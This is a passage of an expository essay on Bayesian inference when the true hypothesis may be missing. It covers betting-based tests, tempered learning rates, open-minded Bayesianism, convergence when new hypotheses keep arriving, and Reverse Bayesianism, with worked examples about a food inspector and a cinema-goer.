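The drawback is that the catch-all no longer means "none of the above". The first version is the hypothesis that half of all dishes are infected, and the second is that the infection rate is fixed but unknown. Each assigns a probability to every possible result, so each is an explicit hypothesis, and the truth may also lie outside the enlarged list.

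The fair-coin version can also miss an obvious failure. If the kitchen really infects 10% of its dishes, the 20% rate of "unclean" is closer to the truth than the fair coin's 50%. Over many dishes the stand-in's posterior falls towards zero, and the inspector becomes certain of "unclean", just as she did without the stand-in. The version that averages over all rates does much better. If 100 of the first 1,000 dishes are infected, the odds favour it over "unclean" by about four trillion to one. But it too assumes that the order of the dishes is irrelevant. If infected and uninfected dishes alternated, it would become the most probable hypothesis and still forecast about 50% for each new dish.

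### Betting against every hypothesis

A bettor can measure how badly a hypothesis fits without believing in any alternative. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, trace this idea to the 1939 thesis of the French mathematician Jean Ville. The bettor starts with $1 and bets on each observation at the odds that the hypothesis implies, never risking more than she has. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, so her expected wealth after the next observation equals her present wealth:

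E[Mₜ | the first t − 1 observations] = Mₜ₋₁

A *test martingale* is a sequence of this kind that starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the bettor becomes rich, the hypothesis looks doubtful. Ville proved a limit on how often this happens by luck. If the hypothesis is true, then for any c of at least 1,

P(her wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

This is *Ville's inequality*. Because the bound holds at all times simultaneously, it is useful to an agent that keeps watching its evidence. Someone who repeats an ordinary significance test after every observation will eventually reject even a true hypothesis. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. With a test martingale,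 the bettor can check as often as she likes and stop at any time, and the bound still holds.

To test a list of hypotheses, she plays a separate game against each one, using the same observations, and reports her *lowest* wealth. Ramdas and colleagues call such a measure an *e-process*. If any hypothesis on the list is true, Ville's limit makes her wealth in that game unlikely to grow large. Her lowest wealth can't exceed that amount, so the same limit applies to it.

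Suppose a bettor accompanies the inspector. She bets all her money on every dish, split between "infected" and "not infected". The share on "infected" is (infected dishes so far + 1) / (dishes so far + 2), so it starts at half. At the odds of "unclean", a ticket that pays $1 for an infected dish costs 20 cents. Her first 50 cents buys 2.5 tickets, so she has $2.50 after the first positive. The other game works the same way, with one-cent tickets.

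| Infected dishes, all tests positive | Share staked on "infected" | Wealth against "clean" | Wealth against "unclean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $50 | $2.50 |
| 2 | 2/3 | $3,333 | $8.33 |
| 3 | 3/4 | $250,000 | $31.25 |
| 4 | 4/5 | $20 million | $125 |
| 5 | 5/6 | $1.67 billion | $521 |

Her lowest wealth after five dishes is $521. If either hypothesis were true, the chance of her lowest wealth ever reaching $521 would be at most 1 in 521.

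Ramdas and colleagues explain that a bettor's wealth against a single hypothesis is always a likelihood ratio, in which the way she divides her stakes serves as the alternative. Here the alternative is the average over all infection rates from the previous calculation, which is why 1/6 divided by 0.00032 also gives 521. Unlike in that calculation, the bettor doesn't need a prior for the alternative, because she can bet on it without thinking it is probably true.

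For the two false coins, she could divide her money equally between heads and tails on each toss. After the 10,000 tosses with 5,034 heads, her lowest wealth would be more than 10⁶⁰⁰ dollars. The agent's posterior can swing between the two hypotheses forever while the evidence against both together keeps growing.

The method still depends on having a suitable strategy. A bettor who looks only at the overall rate won't profit from an alternating pattern if one of the hypotheses has the right rate. She can divide her initial dollar among many strategies, as long as she chooses them without looking at the data. If she puts one cent on a strategy, she will always have at least 1% of what she would have had by putting the whole dollar on it. Logical induction extends this idea to a very large class of betting strategies, called traders. She must also avoid staking everything on one outcome, because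 if she loses all her money, she can't win it back, however strong the later evidence is. A Bayesian who gives a hypothesis a prior of zero has the same problem.

### Learning more slowly

Some failures show up in the agent's own forecasting record. Grünwald and van Ommen found one in their main Bayesian regression experiment. As in their curve-fitting simulation, about half the points were exactly zero, and the agent wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. For each of the other points, they drew 50 random inputs and set the outcome to a tenth of the sum of the first four, plus noise. The agent averaged over models that used 0 to 50 inputs, and the best of these had the right four inputs and coefficients.

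Averaged over 30 runs, the agent's squared prediction error was about three times that of the best model until the agent had seen around 100 points. With 100 possible inputs instead of 50, the agent needed far more data to recover. When the noise really was constant, the extra inputs did no harm.

By another measure, the agent's forecasts were too good. Its overall forecast was a blend of many models, and unlike any one of them, it predicted the exact zeros with great confidence. This raised its logarithmic score above that of the best single model, even though its other predictions were poor. Under the agent's own prior, the chance that the blend outscores the true hypothesis by K or more is at most e⁻ᴷ. In one run, the blend led the best single model by about 30 after some 90 data points, an event with a probability below one in ten trillion under that prior.

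Their remedy is to make each observation count for less, by raising the likelihood to a power η, the *learning rate*:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

This is ordinary conditioning when η = 1, and the agent never learns when η = 0. For the two false coins, a lead of 68 heads gives odds of about 10³² to one when η = 1, but only about two to one when η = 0.01.

Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with a method called SafeBayes, which tests a range of values on the data so far. It scores each value by the posterior-weighted average loss of the individual hypotheses, so the score ignores any advantage from mixing their predictions. In the experiment, SafeBayes quickly found roughly the right number of inputs and predicted well. It needed about twice as much data as when the model was correct, which is reasonable because half the points carried almost no information. With a correct model, it did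 slightly worse than ordinary conditioning. Standard Bayesian methods for choosing η did not work.

They admit that they designed the data to cause trouble, and they leave open how often real data behave this way. A lower learning rate limits the damage while the agent lacks the hypothesis that the noise varies from point to point, but it doesn't supply that hypothesis.

### Expanding too late or too soon

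An agent that demands overwhelming evidence before expanding its hypothesis space will use bad hypotheses for longer. Suppose again that the kitchen infects 10% of its dishes, at a steady rate. The bettor's lowest wealth reaches $100 after about 200 dishes and $10,000 after about 340. Waiting for the larger sum cuts the inspector's maximum risk of a false alarm from 1% to 0.01%, but delays the alarm by about 140 dishes.

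These limits on false alarms apply only if one of the hypotheses is exactly true. Gelman and Shalizi point out that, with enough data, a statistician can reject practically any model in social science. An agent that expanded its hypothesis space after every rejection would therefore never stop expanding it. Gelman and Shalizi look for failures that would spoil the particular conclusions they care about, and tolerate the rest. They usually prefer to build a larger model that contains the old ones as special cases, but they warn that a model that included everything compatible with their knowledge would be unusable.

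Expanding the hypothesis space can also make an agent perform worse. Grünwald and van Ommen's agent did worse with 100 inputs than with 50, because all the additional models shared the same false assumption about noise.

The easiest way to repair a bad fit is to tailor a new hypothesis to the data already seen. After 1,000 dishes, 100 of them infected, someone could propose that the kitchen was bound to infect exactly those 100. This hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, about 10¹⁴¹ times that of the true hypothesis, a rate of 10%. Unless its prior is correspondingly small, it will end up more probable than the true hypothesis, although it may be useless for predicting the next dish. Sterkenburg and de Heide warn that an endless stream of such overfitted hypotheses could keep an agent from ever converging on the truth. The bettor has some protection because she must place each bet before she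 sees the result, so a hypothesis invented after the thousandth dish has earned her nothing yet, however well it fits the first thousand.

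## Adding a new hypothesis to a Bayesian agent

After five positive tests out of five, the food inspector wonders whether her test strips are contaminated. Contaminated strips would come out positive whatever was on the plate. Neither of her hypotheses allows for this, so she wants to add a third and work out its probability given her results, but she can't do this by conditioning alone.

### Old evidence and new theories

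In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians can't explain how evidence supports a theory that scientists think of only later. One of his examples is the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory implies. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in 1915, accounts for the difference, and this seems to be strong support for it. But by 1915 astronomers were already certain of the observation, E. If P(E) = 1, then P(E | T) = 1 too, for any theory T with a positive probability, and Bayes' theorem gives

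P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E) = P(T)

So the evidence leaves the theory's probability unchanged. This is the *problem of old evidence*.

Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that scientists in such cases learn a logical fact, that the new theory implies the old evidence, and that learning this raises the theory's probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic to Jan Sprenger's later version of this idea, but they point out that it assumes the agent already has probabilities for the theory and for its connection with the evidence.

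Some Bayesians think Glymour's argument fails. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, says it contains an elementary error. One natural reply is that if a hypothesis is a probability distribution over possible observations, its likelihood for E doesn't depend on how sure the agent is of E, so it stays the same after the agent has seen E. The agent can then ask what posterior the theory would have had if it had been on the list from the start.

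That calculation needs a prior for the theory, and an agent that hadn't thought of the theory never had one. This is the *problem of new theories*, which Wenmackers and Romeijn regard as more basic than the problem of old evidence. Until the new theory is among the hypotheses to which the agent assigns probabilities, the agent can't even ask whether old evidence supports it.

### A symbol for the catch-all's prior

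Wenmackers and Romeijn call their solution *open-minded Bayesianism*. It keeps conditioning as the rule for new evidence and adds a second rule for new hypotheses. They begin with the set of all probability distributions over the possible observations. The explicit hypotheses cover part of this set, and the catch-all covers the rest. When someone formulates a new hypothesis, the agent removes it from the catch-all ("shaves it off", in Earman's phrase) and adds it to the explicit hypotheses.

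The second rule leaves the probability ratios among the old hypotheses as they were. Wenmackers and Romeijn see this as a natural partner to conditioning, which rules out some possible observations and preserves the ratios among the possibilities that remain. (Whether agents should always preserve old ratios when they notice new possibilities is a separate dispute, about a norm called Reverse Bayesianism.)

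In the *vocal* version of their theory, the agent gives the catch-all a prior τ and a likelihood x, but both are only symbols, with no numerical values. Write L for the claim that one of the explicit hypotheses is true. The agent has ordinary numerical priors given L, and scales them down to make room for the catch-all:

P(Hᵢ) = (1 − τ) × P(Hᵢ | L)

After evidence E, the posterior of an explicit hypothesis is

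P(Hᵢ | E) = (1 − τ) × P(Hᵢ | L) × P(E | Hᵢ) / [(1 − τ) × P(E | L) + τ × x]

Here P(E | L) is the average likelihood of the explicit hypotheses, weighted by their priors given L. The agent can't evaluate the whole expression, because it contains τ and x, but both cancel when the agent compares two explicit hypotheses.

Suppose that someone now formulates a new hypothesis N. The agent goes back to the beginning and splits the catch-all's prior into two parts, a prior p for N and a remainder τ′ for the smaller catch-all:

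τ = p + τ′

It then works out how probable E is under N and applies Bayes' theorem as if N had been on the list all along. The ratio of the new hypothesis to an old one is

P(N | E) / P(Hᵢ | E) = p × P(E | N) / [(1 − τ) × P(Hᵢ | L) × P(E | Hᵢ)]

### The contaminated strips

The inspector's new hypothesis, "contaminated", gives five positive tests a likelihood of 1, while "unclean" gives them 0.00032. If she assigns all three hypotheses equal priors, "contaminated" is now 1 / 0.00032 = 3,125 times as probable as "unclean". Before she considered the new hypothesis, she was almost certain that the kitchen was unclean. Now, supposing that one of the three hypotheses is true, she gives "unclean" a probability of about 0.03% and "contaminated" nearly all the rest. She has ordered no more food to test, so this change comes from adding a hypothesis that the old evidence supports.

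How she recorded the evidence also matters. At first she would have recorded that all five dishes were infected. If the strips are contaminated, she knows only that five strips tested positive, and she has to go back to this more cautious description before she can compare the three hypotheses. Wenmackers and Romeijn conclude that an agent should keep its raw data, because a new hypothesis may change what the data are evidence of. In this example, the new hypothesis also reopens the question she came to settle. Contaminated strips would test positive in any kitchen, so she no longer has much evidence about this one.

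Equal priors favor the new hypothesis too much, since contaminated strips are presumably much rarer than dirty kitchens. But "contaminated" overtakes "unclean" as long as its prior is more than 1/3,125 of the prior of "unclean". If she thinks that one batch of strips in 1,000 is bad and that half of all kitchens are unclean, contamination is still about six times as probable as an unclean kitchen. If only one batch in 100,000 is bad, she should still consider an unclean kitchen more probable.

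### Silence about the catch-all

In the vocal version, τ and x appear in every posterior, so the agent can't put a number on any of its unconditional beliefs. It can't even calculate how much the evidence has raised a hypothesis's probability, because the prior and the posterior contain different unknown terms, which don't cancel when it subtracts one from the other.

The *silent* version avoids the symbols by leaving the catch-all out. The agent states every probability on the supposition that one of its explicit hypotheses is true, and conditions on evidence in the usual way. When a new hypothesis turns up, the agent gives it a posterior q directly and scales the others down to fit. If L′ is the claim that one of the hypotheses on the longer list is true, then

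P(Hᵢ | E, L′) = (1 − q) × P(Hᵢ | E, L)

This rule does not determine q, so the inspector could choose 0.9 or 0.0001. She can work out afterwards which prior would have led to her choice (about 0.14% for q = 0.9), but the rule doesn't require her to. Wenmackers and Romeijn object that this is too much freedom, because the old evidence may have no effect on q.

They therefore recommend a *hybrid*. The agent stays silent about the catch-all while its list of hypotheses is stable. When a new hypothesis arrives, the agent briefly becomes vocal. It takes a prior p for the newcomer out of the catch-all, computes the posteriors of all the explicit hypotheses from the beginning, and falls silent again. On the supposition that the longer list contains the truth, the newcomer's prior is

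p / (1 − τ′)

Wenmackers and Romeijn compare the silent periods to Thomas Kuhn's normal science, in which researchers work within a shared framework, and the vocal moments to his scientific revolutions.

All three versions describe only what an agent should believe if the true hypothesis is on its list. This may not satisfy someone who has to decide whether to close the restaurant. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that an agent that leaves room for theories nobody has thought of can't also have a complete set of unconditional probabilities.

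### Smaller and smaller priors

Earman worried that repeatedly shaving probability off the catch-all hypothesis for new theories would use it up. Suppose an agent reserves a prior of 1/4 for new hypotheses and gives each new hypothesis half of what is left. The first gets 1/8, the second 1/16 and the tenth 1/4,096. Eventually, Earman wrote, a new theory would have "not much of a fighting chance", even if its only disadvantage was that it was proposed late.

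Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that this can't happen to their agent, because its catch-all has no definite prior. We may imagine that prior, τ, as close to 1 as we like, so there is always more probability to assign to new hypotheses. They concede that the worry would return if the agent gave τ a definite value.

Sterkenburg and de Heide doubt that an indefinite prior can constrain the agent. If τ has a definite value that the agent doesn't know, that value still limits how much prior probability the agent can give to new hypotheses. For example, the inspector's two original hypotheses each have a prior of (1 − τ)/2, so the catch-all can supply an equal prior for a third only if τ is greater than 1/3. If τ has no definite value, it sets no limit, and the agent is as free as in the silent version. Sterkenburg and de Heide choose to give τ a definite value because their results depend on there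 being a limit.

They also think Earman worried about the wrong problem, because a small prior is a weak handicap for a hypothesis designed to fit the data. Suppose the rival hypotheses give each result of a coin toss a probability of 1/2, and a new hypothesis, written after the tosses, gives each actual result a probability of 1. The new hypothesis's odds double with each toss, so twelve tosses are enough to make up for a prior of 1/4,096.

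### Using the evidence twice

Earman's other objection is to the prior that the agent assigns after seeing the evidence. The inspector thought of contaminated strips because she had seen five positives, and these results may also have affected how plausible she found the idea. If she then multiplies her prior by a likelihood of 1 for the same five positives, she seems to count them twice.

Wenmackers and Romeijn answer that she can't unlearn the results, but she can base the prior on information that doesn't depend on them, such as manufacturer's records of how often a batch is faulty. This is a good answer where such records exist. It is much less help with a new fundamental theory in physics, because nobody knows how often such theories turn out to be true, and the people judging its plausibility already know which observations it was meant to explain.

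### When new hypotheses keep arriving

If an agent has a grain of truth, its forecasts are guaranteed to merge with the truth. Sterkenburg and de Heide examined whether an open-minded agent gets the same guarantee once somebody has formulated the true hypothesis and the agent has given it a positive prior.

If only finitely many hypotheses are ever added and the final list includes the true one, the agent still converges to the truth, because the ordinary convergence theorem applies once the list stops changing. But the people who propose hypotheses cannot know when they have found the true one, so they may keep proposing others. An agent could reject new hypotheses while its current ones predict well, but it might then keep a poor list for too long. Sterkenburg and de Heide set such screening aside and study an agent that must accept every hypothesis it receives.

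The silent version can fail even when the agent already has the true hypothesis. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the agent has this hypothesis. Every so often, the agent adds a new hypothesis that the next toss is certain to be tails, and gives it a posterior of 20%. Each time, the agent's probability for tails is at least 20%, while the true probability is 10%. If the agent never stops adding such hypotheses, its forecasts never converge to the true probability.

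Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that the hybrid version can also fail, although it can include the obvious remedy, a limit on how much probability the agent gives to new hypotheses. The limit applies if the catch-all has a definite prior, because the new hypotheses together can't receive more probability than the catch-all had.

### A fair coin and a stream of perfect fits

In the counterexample, the coin is fair and the agent already has the hypothesis that it is fair. The agent also reserves some prior probability, say 1/4, for new hypotheses. The i-th new hypothesis receives a prior of 2⁻ⁱ × 1/4, so the reserve never runs out.

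Under each new hypothesis, the coin was certain to produce the exact sequence of heads and tails seen so far, so the hypothesis has a likelihood of 1 on the past data. It gives heads a probability of, say, 0.9 on the next toss and 1/2 on every toss after that.

Before each newcomer arrives there is a gap, during which every hypothesis already on the list gives each toss a probability of 1/2. If the gap is g tosses long, none of those hypotheses has a likelihood above 2⁻ᵍ. Their combined prior is less than 1, so the odds of the newcomer against all of them together are more than

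2⁻ⁱ × 1/4 × 2ᵍ = 2^(g − i − 2)

If the gap is longer than i + 3 tosses, the odds are more than 4 to 1.

| Newcomer | Prior | Tosses in the gap | Advantage in likelihood | Odds against all the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/8 | 5 | at least 32 | over 4 to 1 |
| 2nd | 1/16 | 6 | at least 64 | over 4 to 1 |
| 5th | 1/128 | 9 | at least 512 | over 4 to 1 |
| 10th | 1/4,096 | 14 | at least 16,384 | over 4 to 1 |

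Each new hypothesis therefore starts with a posterior of more than 80%, and the agent's probability for heads on the next toss is more than 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. After that toss, the new hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/2, as the others do, and the agent's forecast returns to 1/2 until the next hypothesis is added. Each gap between additions needs to be only one toss longer than the last, so the tenth new hypothesis can be added after 104 tosses. The agent will keep making badly wrong forecasts however long it watches the coin.

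Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the same thing happens if the other hypotheses make different forecasts from the ones used here, as long as those forecasts stay some fixed distance below certainty. The gaps may have to be longer, though.

### Why the grain of truth does not help

This result is surprising because the true hypothesis keeps the prior that the agent gave it. Each time the agent recomputes its probabilities from the beginning, it uses a prior with a grain of truth that is never smaller than a fixed size, yet the merging theorem doesn't apply.

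The theorem applies to an agent that starts with one prior and uses it for every forecast. The hybrid agent replaces its prior whenever a hypothesis arrives, and which hypotheses arrive depends on how the coin has landed. For each of these priors, the theorem allows failure on a set of sequences with probability zero. Because the coin's results affect which prior the agent adopts, it can adopt one for which the actual sequence is in that set.

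To assess the agent's performance, Sterkenburg and de Heide multiply together the forecasts it made at each toss, along every possible sequence. This gives a single probability distribution, which they call the *completed agent measure*. The merging theorem would apply if this distribution had a grain of truth, but in the counterexample it has none. In some sequences, the coin lands tails each time a newcomer has just made its bad forecast. On each of those tosses the agent gave tails a probability below 0.18, while the true probability was 0.5. After ten newcomers, the probability the agent gave to such a sequence is less than 0.004% of the true one, and the ratio keeps falling towards zero.

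When the agent recomputes its probabilities, it raises the probability of the new hypothesis for having fitted all the earlier tosses. But the agent forecast those tosses without it. The agent starts relying on the hypothesis just before the toss it predicts badly, so the hypothesis makes that forecast worse without having improved any earlier ones.

### Crediting a newcomer with the agent's own record

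Sterkenburg and de Heide repair the hybrid version by changing one number. When a hypothesis arrives, the agent ignores how well it fits the past data. It gives the hypothesis a likelihood equal to the probability that the agent's own forecasts gave to those data:

P(past data | N) = product of the agent's forecasts for what happened

The agent thereby treats the new hypothesis as if it had predicted the data so far exactly as well as the agent itself did. Conditioning doesn't change the probability of a hypothesis with an average record, so the new hypothesis's posterior equals its prior when it is added. From then on, its own forecasts count in the usual way. Sterkenburg and de Heide call an agent that follows this rule *forward-looking*.

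In the coin example, the first new hypothesis now starts with a posterior of 1/7 and moves the forecast for heads from 0.5 to about 0.56. The tenth starts with 1/4,095 and moves the forecast by about 0.0001. A new hypothesis no longer gains an advantage from fitting past data perfectly, and the changes to the forecast shrink toward zero as more hypotheses are added.

The general proof depends on a simple cancellation. When the reserve falls from τ to τ′, the newcomer's share is (τ − τ′)/(1 − τ′), so the older hypotheses keep this fraction of their probability:

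1 − (τ − τ′)/(1 − τ′) = (1 − τ)/(1 − τ′)

To find out how much they keep after many newcomers, we multiply these fractions. The denominator of each one cancels the numerator of the next. If the reserve was τ₀ when the truth joined the list and is τₙ after n more newcomers, then

fraction kept = (1 − τ₀)/(1 − τₙ) ≥ 1 − τ₀

With a reserve of 1/4, new hypotheses can never dilute the older ones by more than a quarter, however many arrive. Suppose the true hypothesis had a posterior of 0.4 when the reserve stood at 1/4. From then on, the agent's actual forecasts give the data at least 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 times their true probability. The completed agent measure now has a grain of truth, so it merges with the truth. Because its next-toss forecasts are always the same as the agent's, the agent's next-toss forecasts also converge to the true probabilities.

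Sterkenburg and de Heide also describe a cruder rule that works, in which the agent chooses each new hypothesis's posterior directly. No single posterior may exceed some cap below 1, and their sum must stay within a fixed budget. They regard this mainly as a technical device, because a budget of posterior probability has no natural meaning, whereas they can interpret a budget of prior probability as the prior of a catch-all.

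### What happens to the old evidence

Wenmackers and Romeijn set out to explain how old evidence can favour a new theory. The forward-looking agent cannot account for this, because it gives every new theory the same credit for the old evidence.

The inspector's forecasts gave the five positives a combined probability of about 0.00016, the average of their likelihoods under "clean" and "unclean". If she follows the forward-looking rule, she also uses this number as their likelihood if the strips are contaminated. Starting from three equal priors, she then assigns 1/3 to "contaminated" and almost 2/3 to "unclean", and has to order more food to find out which is right. Each further positive test multiplies the odds in favour of contamination by five, so she needs six more to exceed the ratio of 3,125 that she got immediately with the hybrid version.

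This delay matters little to an inspector who can order another dish, but it matters more when new data are rare. Under the same rule, general relativity would have received no credit for Mercury's orbit, and physicists would have had to wait for new observations, such as the bending of starlight that astronomers measured during the eclipse of 1919. Einstein didn't adjust his theory to fit Mercury, but the rule would treat it the same as a theory made up to match the data, because the rule depends only on when the hypothesis was introduced.

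The agent can soften the rule when it chooses the new hypothesis's prior. The convergence proof holds however the agent divides the reserve, even if the division depends on the data. So the agent may give a large share to a theory that explains old observations well and seems to have been proposed for independent reasons. But the share cannot exceed the reserve, so with a reserve of 1/4, the inspector could never start the contamination hypothesis above 25%, however plausible she found it. She would also have to rely again on her own judgement of how much the old evidence matters, which a formal rule was supposed to determine.

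An agent that gives full credit for old evidence will sometimes recognise a good new theory immediately, but a stream of hypotheses tailored to that evidence can mislead it forever. The forward-looking agent is protected against such a stream but is slower to accept the good theory. If most new hypotheses come from people who have already studied the data and want to explain them, as in much of science, then giving old evidence less weight seems right. Ignoring it completely is the simplest way to do this for which there is a proof.

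### Experts who may abstain

Sterkenburg and de Heide borrowed their device from computer science, where researchers study how to combine the forecasts of many "experts". An expert can be any forecasting method, including a hypothesis. The researchers don't assume that any expert is right, and ask only how much worse the combined forecast can be than the best expert's.

Freund, Schapire and colleagues extended this theory to experts that sometimes abstain, which they called *specialists*, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (1997). One of their examples is a program that sorts news articles into categories such as politics and sport. Each specialist is tied to one word and predicts only when that word appears in the article. The vocabulary has around 100,000 words, so nearly all the specialists abstain on any given article.

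Their algorithm gives each specialist a weight, and adapts Bayes' theorem as follows:

1. Average the forecasts of the specialists that are active in this round, in proportion to their weights.
2. Observe the outcome.
3. Multiply the weight of each active specialist by the probability it gave to the outcome, divided by the probability that the combined forecast gave to it.
4. Leave the weights of the abstaining specialists alone.

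*Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2009) gives a more general form of this algorithm, which also covers other ways of scoring forecasts. An active specialist gains weight when it does better than the combined forecast and loses weight when it does worse.

Leaving an absent specialist's weight unchanged has the same effect as supposing that the specialist agreed with the combined forecast. The combined forecast is then defined partly in terms of itself, since it is a weighted average over all the specialists, but only the weighted average of the active forecasts satisfies this definition. Suppose two active specialists have weights of 0.2 and 0.1 and forecast 0.6 and 0.9, while specialists with a total weight of 0.7 abstain. The weighted average of the active forecasts is 0.7. If we count the abstainers as having forecast 0.7 too, the weighted average over everyone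 is still 0.7.

Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, call this the "abstention trick" and apply it to experts unknown at the start, treating each new expert as a specialist that has abstained in every earlier round. The algorithm doesn't need the number or identities of future experts in advance, because it can introduce each weight when the expert arrives. The forward-looking agent treats new hypotheses the same way.

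The method extends the Bayesian guarantee about logarithmic scores, where lower is better, to experts that arrive late. If an expert has a prior weight π, and the weights of all the experts that ever appear add up to no more than 1, then

(combined score − expert's score, both counted since the expert arrived) ≤ ln(1/π)

Researchers call the difference on the left the *regret*. In the earlier example, the agent tossed a fair coin but considered only the biases 1/4 and 3/4. If someone adds "the coin is fair" with a prior of 0.01 after 1,000 tosses, the agent's score on later tosses will be at most ln 100 (about 4.6) worse than that of the fair-coin hypothesis. The bound doesn't cover the bad forecasts the agent had already made, which can't be undone.

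Mourtada and Maillard also show that the weights don't have to come out of a fixed reserve. An agent can give every new hypothesis the same initial weight and let the total grow. When there are M hypotheses, including the new one, the new one starts with a 1/M share of the total, and the regret is at most ln M. This partly answers Earman, because the thousandth hypothesis would start with 0.1%, whereas repeatedly halving a reserve would leave it with practically nothing.

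However, the bound now rises as more hypotheses arrive, and the older hypotheses can lose all their probability in the long run, so Sterkenburg and de Heide's proof no longer applies. But the bound rises slowly. If 10,000 hypotheses arrive over a million tosses, the agent's total score is at most 9.2 worse than that of any hypothesis present from the start, which is less than 0.00001 per toss. Such an agent will do well on average, even if a few of its forecasts go wrong from time to time. A fixed reserve is safer for an agent that needs every forecast to eventually be close to the truth.

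### What remains unproved

The guarantee for the forward-looking agent covers only the next observation. Sterkenburg and de Heide don't prove that the agent's probabilities for the next two tosses converge, let alone those for events in the distant future. They conjecture that full merging holds but say they have no proof.

Forecasting several steps ahead is difficult because new hypotheses may arrive in the meantime. The completed agent measure already includes the predictions of hypotheses added later, and it merges fully with the truth. The agent itself can use only the hypotheses it has today, so its current probability for a run of ten heads may differ from the product of its next ten forecasts as it actually makes them. Sterkenburg and de Heide describe individual sequences on which this difference never disappears, but they expect the total probability of such sequences to be zero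 because they are so contrived.

Their theorem also assumes a fixed rule that determines, for every possible sequence of data, which hypotheses are added and how much of the reserve each one gets. The agent needn't know the rule, but the sequences on which convergence fails may differ from rule to rule. This assumption is in slight tension with the idea that new hypotheses come from unpredictable acts of imagination. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that no general theorem can avoid it, because something similar is true of ordinary Bayesian agents. If an agent's list happens to include the hypothesis that the coin will produce exactly the sequence it does produce, the agent will come to predict every toss with near certainty, even though the coin is fair. This coincidence has probability zero for any one list, but for every sequence there is some list on which it happens.

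## What becomes of old beliefs when new possibilities are noticed

When an open-minded agent adds a theory to its list, it keeps the probability ratios among the old theories. This is easy to accept if at most one of the theories can be true. But an agent may also notice a possibility that is compatible with each of its old beliefs and makes some of them look more plausible than others. *Awareness growth* is the general term for coming to consider propositions one had not considered before. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether any rule determines what should then happen to the old probabilities.

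### A film in French or German

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone deciding whether to go to the local cinema without knowing which film is on. She thinks it will be in French or German, and either a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. Then it occurs to her that her French and German are poor, so it also matters whether the language is easy or hard. Each of the four possibilities now splits in two, which is called *refinement*.

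Suppose it occurs to her instead that the film may be a drama. She gains two possibilities, a French drama and a German one, both outside the four she started with. This is *expansion*. One episode can combine refinement and expansion. A refinement also need not split every possibility; for example, if only French films varied in difficulty, only the French possibilities would split.

An agent has reason to change its old probabilities after an expansion, when it sees that its list of possibilities was incomplete. Pettigrew uses bets to show this in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* For a similar example, suppose an agent thinks a film must be a thriller or a comedy, and gives each a probability of 1/2. She is then willing to pay 50p for a ticket worth £1 if the film is a thriller, and 50p for a similar ticket on a comedy. If she buys both, she breaks even on a thriller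 or a comedy but loses £1 if the film is a drama, and she can't make a profit. After a refinement she has no such reason to change her probabilities, because thrillers and comedies still cover every case.

### Keeping the ratios

The best-known rule for both kinds of growth comes from two economists, Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2013. Write P for the agent's probabilities before its awareness grows and P⁺ for those afterwards. In Steele and Stefánsson's general statement of the rule, A and B are any two basic propositions that the agent already entertained, that exclude each other and that both had positive probability. Then

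P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

A basic proposition contains no "not", "and" or "or". Without this restriction, the rule would also cover the pair "thriller" and "not a thriller". Their probabilities always add up to 1, so "thriller" would have to stay at 1/2. "Comedy" would have to stay at 1/2 for the same reason, so "drama" would have probability 0.

Under the restriction, she can give "drama" a probability of 0.2 and lower "thriller" and "comedy" to 0.4 each. If she then learns that the film is not a drama, conditioning returns them to 1/2 each, which explains the name *Reverse Bayesianism*. When she notices the difficulty of the language, "thriller" and "comedy" should both stay at 1/2.

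Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences. Their agent chooses between acts whose results depend on the state of the world, and the results can be lotteries. At each level of awareness, its preferences satisfy five standard axioms:

- It can rank any two acts, and the rankings are transitive.
- If it prefers f to g and g to h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
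- Mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order.
- If it prefers one lottery to another, it also prefers to receive that lottery in any event it considers possible.
- It isn't indifferent between all acts.

Such an agent behaves as if it had a single probability function and maximised expected utility. Under a further axiom, *awareness consistency*, if two acts have the same results in all the newly noticed states, the agent must rank them as it did before it noticed those states.

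The ratio rule follows from awareness consistency. Suppose the filmgoer thinks a thriller is twice as likely as a comedy. She is then indifferent between a prize if the film is a comedy and a 50% chance of the same prize if it is a thriller. Neither bet pays anything if the film is a drama, so awareness consistency keeps her indifferent when she realizes the film could be a drama. She must therefore still think a thriller is twice as likely as a comedy. Karni and Vierø also assumed that the agent's ranking of lotteries stays the same as its awareness grows, but Dominiak and Tserenjigmid later proved that this assumption was redundant.

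### Where the new probability goes

The model builds its list of states from the acts the agent knows about and the consequences it can imagine, rather than taking the list as given. Each state assigns one consequence to every act. In a sequel with the same main title, *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) give the example of an injured athlete. He can take a painkiller or not, and he expects to compete again either next month or next year. Two acts and two consequences make four states. If he thinks of a third consequence, never competing again, there are nine. If he thinks of a third act instead, there are eight, and each old state splits into two.

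Agents can also discover that a known act may have a known consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and about the fever, but not that one could lead to the other. In the model, such a discovery raises the probability of some states from zero, which conditioning cannot do.

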